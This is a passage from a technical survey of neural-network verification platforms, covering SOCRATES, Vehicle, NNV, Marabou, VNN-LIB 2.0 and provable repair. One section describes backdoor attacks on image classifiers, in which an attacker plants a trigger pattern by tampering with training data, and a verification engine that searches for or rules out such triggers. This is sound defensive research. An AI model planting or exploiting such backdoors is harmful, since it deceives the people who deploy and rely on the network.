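- local robustness: d∞(x, x₀) ≤ c ⇒ L(x) = L(x₀)
- global robustness: d∞(x, y) ≤ c ⇒ L(x) = L(y)
- individual fairness: x[0] ≠ y[0] ∧ x[1] = y[1] ∧ … ∧ x[n] = y[n] ⇒ L(x) = L(y)

Here c is a fixed distance and entry 0 is the protected attribute.

Global robustness and fairness quantify over two inputs, x and y, so the user can require consistent outputs without specifying the correct one or choosing a starting input. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, and the network's output for each may be correct on its own. The search space has twice as many dimensions as it would for a single input.

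Quantifying over pairs can also make a property too strict. Global robustness in the form above fails for almost any useful classifier. Suppose the small network from the first section assigns label 1 when its output exceeds 1, and label 0 otherwise. At (0.5, 0) the output is exactly 1, and at (0.51, 0) it is 1.02, so two inputs only 0.01 apart get different labels although nothing is wrong. The same happens wherever the inputs form a connected region and the network uses at least two labels, because on any path between inputs with different labels, taken in steps shorter than c, the label must change at some step. A more sensible requirement limits how much the scores can change, and the grammar can express this too, for example as M(x)[i] − M(y)[i] ≤ 0.1 for each score.

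Two-input properties can also concern how simple a network is. If p and q are two yes-or-no questions about an input, the property

p(x) = p(y) ∧ q(x) = q(y) ⇒ L(x) = L(y)

holds only if the answers to p and q fully determine the label. A proof would mean that a small decision tree could replace the network.

### How the falsifier searches

The falsifier converts "P holds and Q fails" into a number, the loss, which is zero at a counterexample and positive everywhere else. The rules follow the grammar:

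| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | loss(A) + loss(B) |
| A ∨ B | loss(A) × loss(B) |
| a ≥ b | max(0, b − a) |
| a > b | max(0, b − a + k) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a ≠ b | 0 if they differ, k if they are equal |

The constant k is 10⁻⁹ and ensures that a strict inequality counts as satisfied only when it holds. Adding works for "and" because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, while multiplying works for "or" because a single zero factor makes the product zero.

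For property 2, a counterexample has to meet the precondition and give "clear of conflict" the highest of the five scores M₀ to M₄. The loss is

max(0, 55,947.691 − x[0]) + max(0, 1,145 − x[3]) + max(0, x[4] − 60) + the sum of max(0, Mⱼ − M₀ + k) for j = 1 to 4

For one of the networks, Pham and colleagues give a counterexample at the edge of the permitted region. Its scores, in the network's rescaled units, are 0.0343, −0.0230, 0.0210, −0.0179 and 0.0223. The precondition terms are all zero, M₀ is the highest score, and the loss is 0.

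Now suppose a nearby input gives the same scores except that M₀ is 0.0200. Two other scores exceed it, by 0.0010 and 0.0023, so the loss is 0.0033 (ignoring k). The search can reduce the loss by moving the input in a direction that raises M₀ relative to those two scores. If the intruder were also 100 feet too close, the first term would add 100 to the loss, far more than the scores contribute. The same 100 feet would add less than 0.002 in the network's rescaled units, so the choice of units affects where the search goes.

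By default, the engine minimises the loss with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation routine that follows the gradient, estimates the curvature from earlier steps, and keeps every input within its range. The routine stops when further small steps bring almost no improvement, though the loss may still be above zero. The engine can therefore find a counterexample, finish without one, or run out of time.

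A gradient method also needs a loss with a useful slope. Applying the rule for "=" directly to L(x) = 0 would give the loss |L(x) − 0|, which is flat except where it jumps from one whole number to another. The calculation above therefore compares scores instead of labels. The rule for "≠" has no useful slope either, but this rarely blocks the search because almost any step makes two equal numbers differ.

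### An age of 2.8769

In the paper's fairness example, the tiny differences that satisfy "≠" lead to an odd result. The network predicts from 13 features whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The task is to check whether changing only age, race or gender can change the label for one person from the Census Income dataset, whose age entry is 4. In less than a second, the falsifier found that changing the age entry to 2.8769 and nothing else switches the label from 1 to 0. Pham and colleagues conclude that the network is not fair around this person.

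But the age entry is a code for an age group. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the same dataset and states that all 13 features are categorical, so nobody has an age code of 2.8769. The input violates the property in the task file, which allows any number within the range, but it does not show that the network treats any two possible people differently. The label changes somewhere between 2.8769 and 4, and the example does not show whether it has already changed at 3.

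The sizes of the models that Sun and colleagues built from this dataset imply nine age groups, five races and two genders, which makes only 90 versions of this person. Running the network on all of them would give an exact answer with very little work. Alternatively, the user could write the missing condition into the property as x[0] = 1 ∨ x[0] = 2 ∨ … ∨ x[0] = 9. The language allows this, although the resulting product of nine distances would be awkward to minimise.

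Rounding is a bigger problem for text than for images. A small change to the numbers that represent a word will rarely produce another word, whereas valid pixel values are only 1/255 apart and these tasks permit changes of 0.1 or more.

### What the falsifier found and missed

SOCRATES comes with a repository of 12,347 tasks. Pham and colleagues took most of the networks from papers on earlier tools and trained the four text networks themselves. In the table, CIFAR refers to a collection of small colour photographs, and the MNIST challenge is a public contest to fool a particular network.

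| Tasks | Networks | Number of tasks | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ten properties | 45 | 171 | 28 |
| Local robustness, MNIST and CIFAR | 21 | 1,661 | 743 |
| Local robustness, text | 4 | 377 | 144 |
| Individual fairness | 3 | 285 | 77 |
| MNIST challenge (δ = 0.3) | 1 | 9,853 | 473 |

Four out of five tasks concern the same network, so the repository is less varied than its size suggests. Each fairness task starts from one given person, as in the age example, so none of them tests the two-input form of the property. The doubt about the age of 2.8769 applies to the 77 counterexamples too.

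The ACAS Xu tasks allow the falsifier's results to be checked against violations that Reluplex had already found. Reluplex found violations of property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, and the falsifier found them on 28. The falsifier also missed the violation of property 8, so it missed at least eight violations in total. Pham and colleagues suggest that a search that ends without a counterexample is slight evidence for the property. However, at least seven of the eight networks where the search on property 2 ended this way violate the property.

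The paper's comparison with Reluplex is weak evidence of what Reluplex can do. Reluplex settled only 21 of the 171 ACAS Xu tasks, but it had one minute for each, and Katz and colleagues had given it hours or days. SOCRATES needed 1 hour 49 minutes for everything in the table except the MNIST challenge, which took another 15 hours.

Comparisons with RefineZono and RefinePoly, two incomplete verifiers, are more informative because they show how a falsifier and a verifier complement each other. One small convolutional network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks more robust. On its 99 tasks, RefinePoly proved 95 and the falsifier found counterexamples for three others, leaving one open. On a tanh network trained against attacks, RefineZono proved none of 100 tasks and the falsifier found counterexamples for three, leaving 97 open. The paper recommends running the falsifier first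 and a verifier only if the falsifier finds no counterexample. This is sensible because the falsifier is fast, but how many tasks the pair can settle depends mainly on the verifier.

### Estimating how often a property fails

The other engine uses statistical model checking, which estimates from random samples how often a system meets a requirement. It gives up on "for all" and asks about p, the share of inputs meeting the precondition that also meet the postcondition. The user chooses four numbers:

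- θ, the share to test for
- δ, half the width of a zone around θ in which either answer is acceptable
- α, the tolerated chance of rejecting a network whose share is at least θ + δ
- β, the tolerated chance of accepting a network whose share is at most θ − δ

The engine does not fix the number of samples in advance. It runs a sequential probability ratio test, which decides after every sample whether to stop. Write p₀ for θ + δ and p₁ for θ − δ. The test keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better p₁ explains the results so far than p₀ does:

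1. Draw a random input, and discard it if it does not meet the precondition.
2. If it meets the postcondition, multiply the ratio by p₁/p₀, which is a little below 1.
3. If it violates the postcondition, multiply the ratio by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is above 1.
4. Accept if the ratio has fallen to β/(1 − α) or less, reject if it has reached (1 − β)/α or more, and otherwise draw again.

Pham and colleagues apply this test to property 2 on one ACAS Xu network with θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005 and α = β = 0.05. With these settings, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9895 and each failure multiplies it by 1.22. The test accepts if the ratio falls to 0.0526 and rejects if it rises to 19, so 280 passes in a row are enough to accept and 15 failures in a row to reject.

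In the reported run, the test accepted the property after 300 samples, the number it needs when 299 pass and one fails. If the figure is exact, the engine drew a counterexample and still accepted the property. That would be correct, because one failure in 300 fits well with a pass rate above 95%. The falsifier also found a violation on this network in less than a second.

The full results also show that a network can usually satisfy a property without always satisfying it. At θ = 0.95, the test accepted property 2 on all 36 networks, although the falsifier had found counterexamples on 28 of them. At θ = 0.99, it rejected the property on 22. On those 22 networks, then, roughly 1% to 5% of the sampled inputs violate the property, a useful estimate that neither a proof nor a single counterexample would provide.

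The test misses almost all rare failures. On the MNIST challenge at θ = 0.99, it accepted 9,657 of the 9,853 tasks and rejected 196, but the falsifier had found counterexamples for 473. So the test accepted at least 277 images with a known counterexample. Raising θ reduces the number of such cases but does not eliminate them, and the result depends on the sampling distribution, as it does in NNV's probabilistic mode.

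The method needs little computing. It averaged fewer than 300 samples per task, and at each setting of θ it finished all 2,494 tasks outside the MNIST challenge in under an hour. Preconditions can slow it down, though. For fairness, two people drawn independently from continuous ranges will practically never match on every unprotected feature, so a tool that only discards unsuitable samples might never find a valid pair. It has to copy the first person and change the protected attribute instead.

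### Checking for backdoors

At least two later verification tools run on SOCRATES, both from the same research group. The more ambitious one deals with backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a network, often by tampering with its training data. Any image carrying a small pattern (the trigger) then gets a label the attacker chose. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to show that no trigger of a given size succeeds on more than a chosen share of images. They wrote their method as a SOCRATES engine.

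The method joins the platform's two approaches, random testing and guided search, to a real verifier:

1. Draw K random images and choose a target label.
2. Go through every position for the trigger. A 3 × 3 square has 676 possible positions on a 28 × 28 image.
3. At each position, let the nine trigger pixels take any value, and use DeepPoly bounds to derive constraints that a successful trigger must meet on each image.
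4. If the constraints from all K images contradict each other, no trigger at that position fools them all. If they do not, minimise a loss based on the scores to look for an actual trigger.

The sequential test then extends the result beyond the images drawn. A trigger that works on 90% of all images works on all five images in a random set with probability about 0.9⁵, or 59%. So if more than 41% of random sets of five are provably safe, no such trigger exists. In the paper's worked example, with both error rates at 1%, the test stopped after 95 sets for one target label. That is the smallest number possible, so all 95 sets were safe.

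With these values of K and θ, Pham and Sun verified three of six small networks for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. When they lowered the success rate to 80%, the engine unexpectedly produced working triggers for two labels on one of the tanh networks, although nobody had planted a backdoor in it. They suggest that these triggers are universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that happen to fool a network on most images.

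They also proved, for 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label, that no 3 × 3 trigger fools the network on every one of up to 100 selected images. These combinations cover all the larger networks, including one with 1,024 units per layer. The result is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if a trigger fails on only one image, and a trigger that worked on the other 99 would still be a serious backdoor.

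They also tested the engine on triggers they had planted themselves, by stamping a white square on a fifth of the training images for 45 networks. The attack worked on 33 of them, and the engine recovered the exact square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds on average. The conditions were favourable, however, because the search used only images on which the planted square was known to work, so a perfect trigger was certain to exist. Nobody could select images that way outside the laboratory.

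The guarantee covers triggers that replace the same block of pixels in every image, but not triggers that change with the image. A larger block loosens the bounds and makes an inconclusive answer more likely.

### Checking group fairness

Sun and colleagues built the other tool on SOCRATES. It checks group fairness, which compares the rates at which groups receive an outcome. For gender, with a limit of 0.1, the requirement is

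|P(label 1 | male) − P(label 1 | female)| ≤ 0.1

The SOCRATES language cannot express this because it has no probabilities. Their tool instead learns a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The simplest version for gender has five states: a start, two genders and two labels. The tool runs the network on random inputs and counts how often each gender leads to each label. For the Census Income network, it needed 2,850 runs and estimated probabilities of 0.8796 for men and 0.8483 for women. The difference of 0.0313 is within the limit.

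Seven of the eight cases tested passed. The exception was a network trained on German credit data, where the rates for different age groups differed by up to 0.1683. The same network passed when the ages were merged into two groups for a comparison with other tools, so the verdict can depend on how the user draws the groups.

The samples are too small to support the paper's stated accuracy of 0.005 for each rate with 95% confidence. A sample of about 1,400 random women gives a rate near 0.85 only to within about 0.02. By the paper's formula, an accuracy of 0.005 would take roughly 50,000 samples of each gender. The verdict on gender still holds, since 0.03 is far enough below 0.1.

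The choice of inputs is a deeper problem. For the census, credit and bank networks, the tool drew every feature independently and uniformly, so the artificial men and women had the same mix of occupations and working hours. A network can favour men through such features without using gender, and this sampling hides the effect. The user can supply a realistic distribution instead, and would need to do so to find out how the network treats actual applicants.

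The Markov chain is useful when a network fails, because extra states for other features or hidden units can show which of them contribute most to the difference. The tool then adjusts the corresponding weights. On the German credit network, this reduced the difference from 0.1683 to 0.1125 and the accuracy from 100% to 94.5%. The repaired network was fairer, but the difference still exceeded the limit of 0.1. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARE, a later repair tool that uses the same search method to adjust weights.

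It is unclear whether anyone still maintains SOCRATES. SMU's project page describes it as "still in active development" and lists testing, verification and repair among its functions, but the page is undated. The two verification tools built on it date from 2021 and 2022.

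## How the platforms compare in design and scope

SOCRATES combined a file format, a property language and its own engines in one small program. Most platforms available in 2026 focus on part of that job. Front ends such as DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle translate one task for many verifiers, which then carry out the proof. Toolboxes such as Marabou, NNV and α,β-CROWN contain the engines that produce the proof. Experiment managers such as Auto-Verify and ADA-VERONA run verifiers over large collections of tasks and help the user choose among them.

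### Front ends

DNNV was useful in 2021 because it supported so many verifiers, but its selection is now dated. It installs only on Python 3.7 to 3.9, and its developers have tested it on Linux. It supports nine verifiers, including Reluplex, Marabou and nnenum, but not α,β-CROWN, PyRAT or NeuralSAT, which took three of the first four places in the 2026 competition. A front end saves users from learning each verifier's format, but someone has to keep writing adapters as the verifiers change.

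CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, focuses more on how users specify properties. Its language derives from WhyML, a typed language for proving properties of ordinary programs. A user can define "robust" once, name a network file and a data file, and check the property on every image in the data. CAISAR can handle several networks in one property and make several verifiers work together. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its types do not record the size of an input. If someone pairs a network with images of the wrong size, the mistake appears only when the program runs.

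Vehicle's types include sizes, so its compiler catches size errors before any verifier runs. Vehicle connects to fewer verifiers than CAISAR does. Its main purpose is to link a proof about a network to a proof about the machine that the network controls.

### One task from the road to the verifier and back

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind, whose speed changes by at most 1 per time step, pushes the car sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns c(x, y), a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

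No verifier for networks alone can answer that question, because it also concerns the wind, the sensor and the passage of time. The user therefore has to find a property of the network that is strong enough to imply the goal:

for all x, y: |x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The figure of 1.25 follows from the car's motion. If e is the error in the current reading and e′ the error in the previous one, the car's next position is

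(c(x, y) + 2x − y) + next change in the wind − 2e + e′

The property keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size. The other terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the next position is less than 3 metres (half the width of the road) from the centre. A car that has stayed on the road for two steps therefore stays on it for a third, and repeating the argument covers a drive of any length. Daggitt and colleagues wrote this part of the proof in Agda, an interactive theorem prover in which a person writes the proof and the computer checks each step.

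The rest is a question about the network, and Vehicle turns it into verifier queries as follows:

1. The network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the user's specification includes the conversion x₀ = (x + 4)/8, and the same for y and x₁. It declares only the type of the network. As Vehicle's *Networks* page explains, the user supplies the actual model file when compiling.
2. Vehicle replaces x with 8x₀ − 4 and y with 8x₁ − 4. The range |x| ≤ 3.25 becomes 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, and with y₀ for the network's output, the expression becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4.
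3. A counterexample must make this expression at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Marabou accepts only one of these conditions at a time, so Vehicle writes two queries with the same ranges:
   - 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
   - −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25
4. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, Vehicle reports that the property holds. If it finds one, Vehicle converts the numbers back into metres.

Suppose the network returned −5 at x₀ = 0.90625 and x₁ = 0.5. The left side of the second query would be −5.5, so Marabou would return this point as a solution. Vehicle would translate it into a current reading of 3.25 metres and a previous reading of 0 metres, which are much easier to interpret than a value such as 0.90625. An engineer could see from these readings that the car is at the edge of the road and that the network is steering back too weakly, since the property requires a change between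 −7.75 and −5.25.

Vehicle stores the verification result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. Agda then checks the hash instead of rerunning Marabou each time. If someone retrains the network, the file changes and the Agda proof stops working until Vehicle has verified the new version. Agda accepts Vehicle's report without checking Marabou's reasoning, so an error in Vehicle or Marabou could produce a false theorem.

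Other tools, including CORA and NNV, analyse the network and its surroundings together and follow the system forward step by step. Daggitt (2026) notes in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* that these tools cover only a fixed number of steps and slow down quickly as that number grows. The proof by induction has no such limit, but a person has to find the right property of the network, which would be much harder for a real car than for this toy example.

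### Toolboxes

NNV covers the widest range of networks and properties. Version 3 applies the star set described earlier to new kinds of data. For a video, the centre of the set is a whole clip, and each direction is one way the clip may change. For a graph network, which takes linked points as input, the star set also stores the links. Developers who add a data type must supply rules for its layers but can reuse the code that carries the sets through the network.

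The same idea lets NNV treat the weights as uncertain instead of the inputs. This matters for quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits moves a weight by up to about 0.2% of its layer's range. Tumlin and colleagues allowed changes of this size in one layer of a digit classifier and proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, compared with 13 using an earlier method, Certificated-Robust. The result does not yet cover a quantised network, because quantisation rounds every layer and NNV does not model the network's rounded arithmetic.

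NNV also checks two kinds of fairness, under names that can mislead. Tumlin and colleagues use "counterfactual fairness" for the strict property defined earlier, in which only the protected attribute changes, and "individual fairness" for the requirement that similar inputs get similar outcomes. NNV reports the share of tested inputs for which it could prove the property. If that share is 90%, the other 10% may or may not be treated unfairly.

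n2v rebuilds much of NNV in Python, with direct support for PyTorch, so its users do not have to buy MATLAB. CORA does require MATLAB. It analyses networks alone or as controllers of a moving system, and it can also train networks to be more robust.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, stands out because it can produce proof certificates. A separate, much simpler program can check them, so the user doesn't have to trust the whole verifier. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the certificates cover several activation functions made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language designed for proofs. This second checker computes exactly but is slower.

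α,β-CROWN separates bounding from searching. Its library, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds for almost any PyTorch network, and the verifier adds branch and bound on top. Other developers can use the library alone, and SuperSimple does exactly that. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, has a similar division. Its front end translates networks and properties into an internal format, and its back end generates constraints separately from solving them. ACT also runs sample inputs through the network and checks that every value lies within the computed bounds, which can expose errors in the verifier.

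PyRAT, like CAISAR, comes from CEA. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers claim that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The developers do not claim this for graphics processors (GPUs), which PyRAT uses for larger networks. A user may therefore have to choose between a faster answer and one that also covers rounding errors.

Experiment managers such as Auto-Verify and ADA-VERONA help users run existing verifiers and add no proof method of their own. Auto-Verify gives several verifiers a common Python interface and can combine them into a portfolio that works on the same task. ADA-VERONA organises robustness experiments over sets of networks and images. A portfolio can settle more tasks than any single verifier in it, but each verdict is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it.

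### NeVer 2.0 and the attempt to include repair

*NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) is intended to combine training, verification and repair in one system. The prototype trains a network in PyTorch, prunes weights or units that contribute little, and passes the result to a verifier (Marabou, ERAN or MIPVerify). To repair the network, it adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data and retrains it.

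Retraining may remove those counterexamples but leave or introduce others, so the user has to verify the new network from the beginning. Guidotti and colleagues' experiments cover pruning, which makes verification easier, but not this step. On the smaller of two networks for MNIST digits, the three verifiers completed no queries before pruning and 18, 16 and 20 after the best pruning treatment. ERAN already completed 20 after the special training that precedes pruning, so removing units explains only part of the improvement. On the larger network, the heavier treatments hardly helped. A proof about a pruned network does not apply to the original, so the user has to deploy the pruned version.

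NeVer2's current code has moved towards verification. Its *Command-line interface* page describes two of the tool's own algorithms, one of which combines star sets with linear programming. AIREPAIR, by contrast, is a platform for repair methods.

### The platforms side by side

The table omits the experiment managers because their scope depends on the verifiers they run. "Inherited" means the answer depends on the chosen verifier. The last column gives the latest dated version, competition entry or description.

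| Platform | Networks | Properties | Guarantee | Repair | Language | Hardware | Licence | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNV | ONNX, inherited limits | input-output rules, robustness | inherited | none | Python 3.7–3.9 | inherited | Gurobi for several verifiers | 2021 |
| CAISAR | ONNX, several at once | robustness over data sets, rules across networks | inherited | none | WhyML-based | inherited | inherited | 2025 |
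| Vehicle | ONNX, several at once | linear rules in real-world units | inherited, with export to theorem provers | fine-tuning, no guarantee | own language | inherited | open source | June 2026 |
| Marabou | fully connected, convolutional | linear rules, robustness | proof, with certificates for some activations | none | C++, Python | CPU | open source | 2024 |
| NNV 3 | also recurrent, graph, video and control networks | safety, robustness, fairness, weight changes | proof or statistical | none | MATLAB | CPU; GPU for statistical mode | MATLAB | September 2026 |
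| n2v | PyTorch, ONNX | safety, robustness | proof or statistical | none | Python | CPU, GPU | open source | July 2026 |
| CORA | feedforward and control networks | safety, robustness | proof | none | MATLAB | GPU | MATLAB | July 2026 |
| PyRAT | also recurrent and transformer | safety, robustness, rules across networks | proof, complete for ReLU | none | Python | CPU, GPU | closed source, free for academic research | July 2026 |
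| ACT | PyTorch, ONNX | safety, robustness | proof | none | Python | CPU, GPU | Gurobi optional | July 2026 |
| α,β-CROWN | also recurrent and transformer | safety, robustness | proof, complete for ReLU | none | Python | CPU, GPU | Gurobi for some tasks | July 2026 |
| NeVer 2.0 | fully connected ReLU | robustness, input-output rules | inherited | retraining on counterexamples | Python | inherited | GPL 3.0 with Commons Clause | 2020 |

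Only two of the eleven platforms change a network in response to a property, and neither proves that the change worked. Vehicle's entry refers to its training function, which users can also apply to an already trained network.

In the column on network types, support for a type often means support for small examples of it. In the 2026 competition, the benchmark devoted to vision transformers uses networks with at most 76,000 parameters, whereas language models have billions. Another benchmark that includes vision transformers has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but its properties vary only five input values. The YOLO object detector in the same competition takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the core of the original network with a much smaller one. The text benchmark checks a network of about 4,000 parameters that receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers.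 The language model that produces those numbers is not part of the proof. Tumlin and colleagues describe their tests of NNV's new features as demonstrations of feasibility and deliberately kept the test sets small.

How hard a network is to analyse depends on more than its size. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than any of its transformers. As the earlier discussion of unstable units suggests, a large network can be easier to analyse than a small one if the change to its input is smaller.

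Hardware matters more than it did for Reluplex. Six of the toolboxes in the table entered the 2026 competition, where each team could choose among machines of equal cost. Their teams all chose a machine with 32 processor cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory over one with 64 cores and no GPU. NNV uses the GPU only for its statistical mode.

Licences can be a bigger obstacle than hardware for a company. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer problems, is free for academic users. NNV and CORA require MATLAB. PyRAT is free for research, but it is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect the code that produces its results.

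### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

Most of these tools now accept properties written in VNN-LIB. A version 1.0 file lists conditions on the inputs, whose names begin with X, and on the outputs, whose names begin with Y. Together, these conditions describe a counterexample to the property.

This simple design helped many tools adopt the format, but it also ruled out many properties. A file could refer to only one network with one input and one output, so it could not express properties that compare two inputs or two networks, or that involve values inside the network. It also could not refer to a whole list of inputs at once, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could fill a couple of thousand lines. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with 792 inputs and ten classes.

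Researchers worked around the one-network limit by merging two copies of a network into a single ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) see two drawbacks in this. The merged file does not record that its two halves are the same network, so the verifier cannot transfer bounds from one to the other. The verified file also differs from the one to be deployed.

Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different languages. It had no types, so a user could not state whether a proof had to hold for exact real numbers or for the floating-point numbers that computers use. It had no mathematical definition of what a file means, so nobody could prove that a tool had read a file correctly.

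### What version 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December. A VNN-LIB file now begins with the version number and a declaration of each network, including the type and shape of its inputs and outputs, followed by the conditions.

Version 1.0 had no direct way to express monotonicity, which requires that raising one input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The following query (version line omitted) checks whether the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), violates monotonicity in x1.

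```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] -1.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= C[0] A[0]))
(assert (== C[1] A[1]))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

Entry 0 is x1 and entry 1 is x2. The query is satisfied by two inputs, A and C, with the same x2, where C has an x1 at least as high as A's but a lower output. No such pair exists, because raising x1 raises both sums and a ReLU's output never falls when its sum rises. A verifier should therefore return UNSAT. The same query for x2 has a solution, because raising x2 from −1 to 0 while x1 is 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

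The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file. Each output can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, so even exact bounds on B and D separately cannot rule out that D is lower. A verifier therefore has to track the difference between the two copies. PyRAT's developers report that its zonotopes, which record how values depend on each other, made it possible to verify this kind of property.

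For a comparison of two networks, `isomorphic-to` replaces `equal-to`. It declares that they have the same structure but possibly different weights, as when one is a retrained or quantised version of the other. To check that their outputs never differ by more than 0.1, the user sets the inputs equal and replaces the last condition with

```
(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) 0.1) (> (- D[0] B[0]) 0.1)))
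```

The standard does not allow comparisons between numbers of different types, such as 16-bit and 32-bit, which is a problem if the networks store numbers differently. Declaring everything as `real`, as above, avoids this, but it also lets the verifier ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then be unsound for the network as it actually runs. They included the option because many existing verifiers reason about real numbers anyway, and the user now has to accept the risk explicitly.

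Version 2.0 also supports networks with several inputs, such as an image and data about it, or several outputs. It supports conditions on hidden layers too. Its grammar lets a property multiply one variable by another. Ladner and colleagues list such nonlinear terms as new, but Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are unchanged. The grammar has no division or exponential function, so users cannot write out a softmax in a property.

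The language comes with a standard command line, including a command that makes a verifier list the features it supports. The VNN-LIB project collects these lists in a searchable database, so a user can find, for instance, which verifiers accept polynomial terms and convolutional layers. Because the verifiers' own programs produce the lists, an entry shows which features a verifier accepts but not how large a network it can handle.

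Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick but is not complete. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. These four include monotonicity and equivalence properties for ACAS Xu. Where both versions were available, tools fell back on the 1.0 file whenever they could not read something in the 2.0 file.

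### The case for a specification language

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has focused on faster algorithms and neglected the language for stating what a network should do. A developer may need the same property to train the network, to verify it, and to prove something about the larger system. Today that usually means writing the property in three formats, and only the developer's judgement ensures that the three versions agree. Researchers have found mismatches between training and verification even for plain robustness.

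A second part of the argument concerns the embedding gap, the paper's term for the difference between quantities people understand and the numbers a network receives. The invalid age code of 2.8769 in the SOCRATES example came from this gap. Listing every valid code with "or" would exclude 2.8769, but each "or" slows verification, so people usually give only the lowest and highest values.

The paper compares eight tools on five features: rigorous semantics, a way to bridge the embedding gap, handling of how the network actually runs, proof certificates and support for training. No tool has more than three, and α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, has none. Developers of Vehicle, CAISAR, Marabou and PyRAT helped write the paper, and the choice of features reflects their interests. A user who only needs local robustness on a standard network may lose little by using α,β-CROWN directly.

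Vehicle addresses much of this argument by compiling one specification, written in metres or other familiar units, to verifier queries, code for a theorem prover and a loss function for training. The loss resembles the one in the SOCRATES falsifier, but SOCRATES changes the input to find a violation, while Vehicle changes the network's weights to remove violations. In one version of the loss, 0 stands for true and 1 for false, "A or B" becomes a × b, and "A and B" becomes a + b − ab. Training with this loss makes violations less likely but does not exclude them, so the network must still be verified afterwards. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification agree with the original specification, but they have not proved this for the export to theorem prover code.

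VNN-LIB 2.0 works one level below Vehicle. It does not represent metres or data sets, but it defines precisely what a query means, and Roy and colleagues checked the whole definition for consistency in Agda. Vehicle now produces queries in VNN-LIB 2.0. The meaning of the network remains a weak point. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the new standard lists what a network format must define and relies on ONNX to supply those definitions. A working group has been preparing a precise version of part of ONNX since 2024 and had announced no release date by May 2026.

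Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle can verify only what Marabou supports, which means linear conditions that do not mix "for all" and "there exists". When a specification breaks these limits, Vehicle reports which part is responsible. Daggitt and colleagues also acknowledge that Vehicle suits problems where someone can state the correct behaviour, as with the car, and is hard to apply to images and text. Nobody has a formula that separates all pictures of pedestrians from all other pictures. For such networks, a specification language makes it easier to state robustness around known examples but does not define a correct answer.

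## Repair with a proof

A verifier can show that the small network from the first section breaks the rule "y is at most 1.5", but the network still needs fixing. Provable repair changes the network and proves that the new version obeys the rule on a stated set of inputs. A repair is more useful when its proof covers more inputs and the change destroys less correct behaviour.

### Changing the last layer

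Write the output of the small network with its weights visible:

y = w1·h1 + w2·h2

Both weights start at 1. The two diagonals of the input square, where x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, cut it into four triangles. No ReLU switches inside a triangle, so y is linear there and reaches its maximum at a corner. The corner (1, 1) gives 2·w1, the corner (1, −1) gives 2·w2, and all the others give 0. The repaired weights must therefore satisfy

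2·w1 ≤ 1.5 and 2·w2 ≤ 1.5

and the smallest change takes (w1, w2) from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75). The result needs no further verification, because the corners already account for every point in the square.

The repair also changes outputs that were already acceptable. At (0.5, 0), for example, it lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.75. If another program acts whenever y exceeds 0.9, the repair has broken a correct response. Such a loss is called drawdown. The original network broke the rule on about 14% of the square, but the repair changes the output on 75% of it.

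### Separate channels for switching and values

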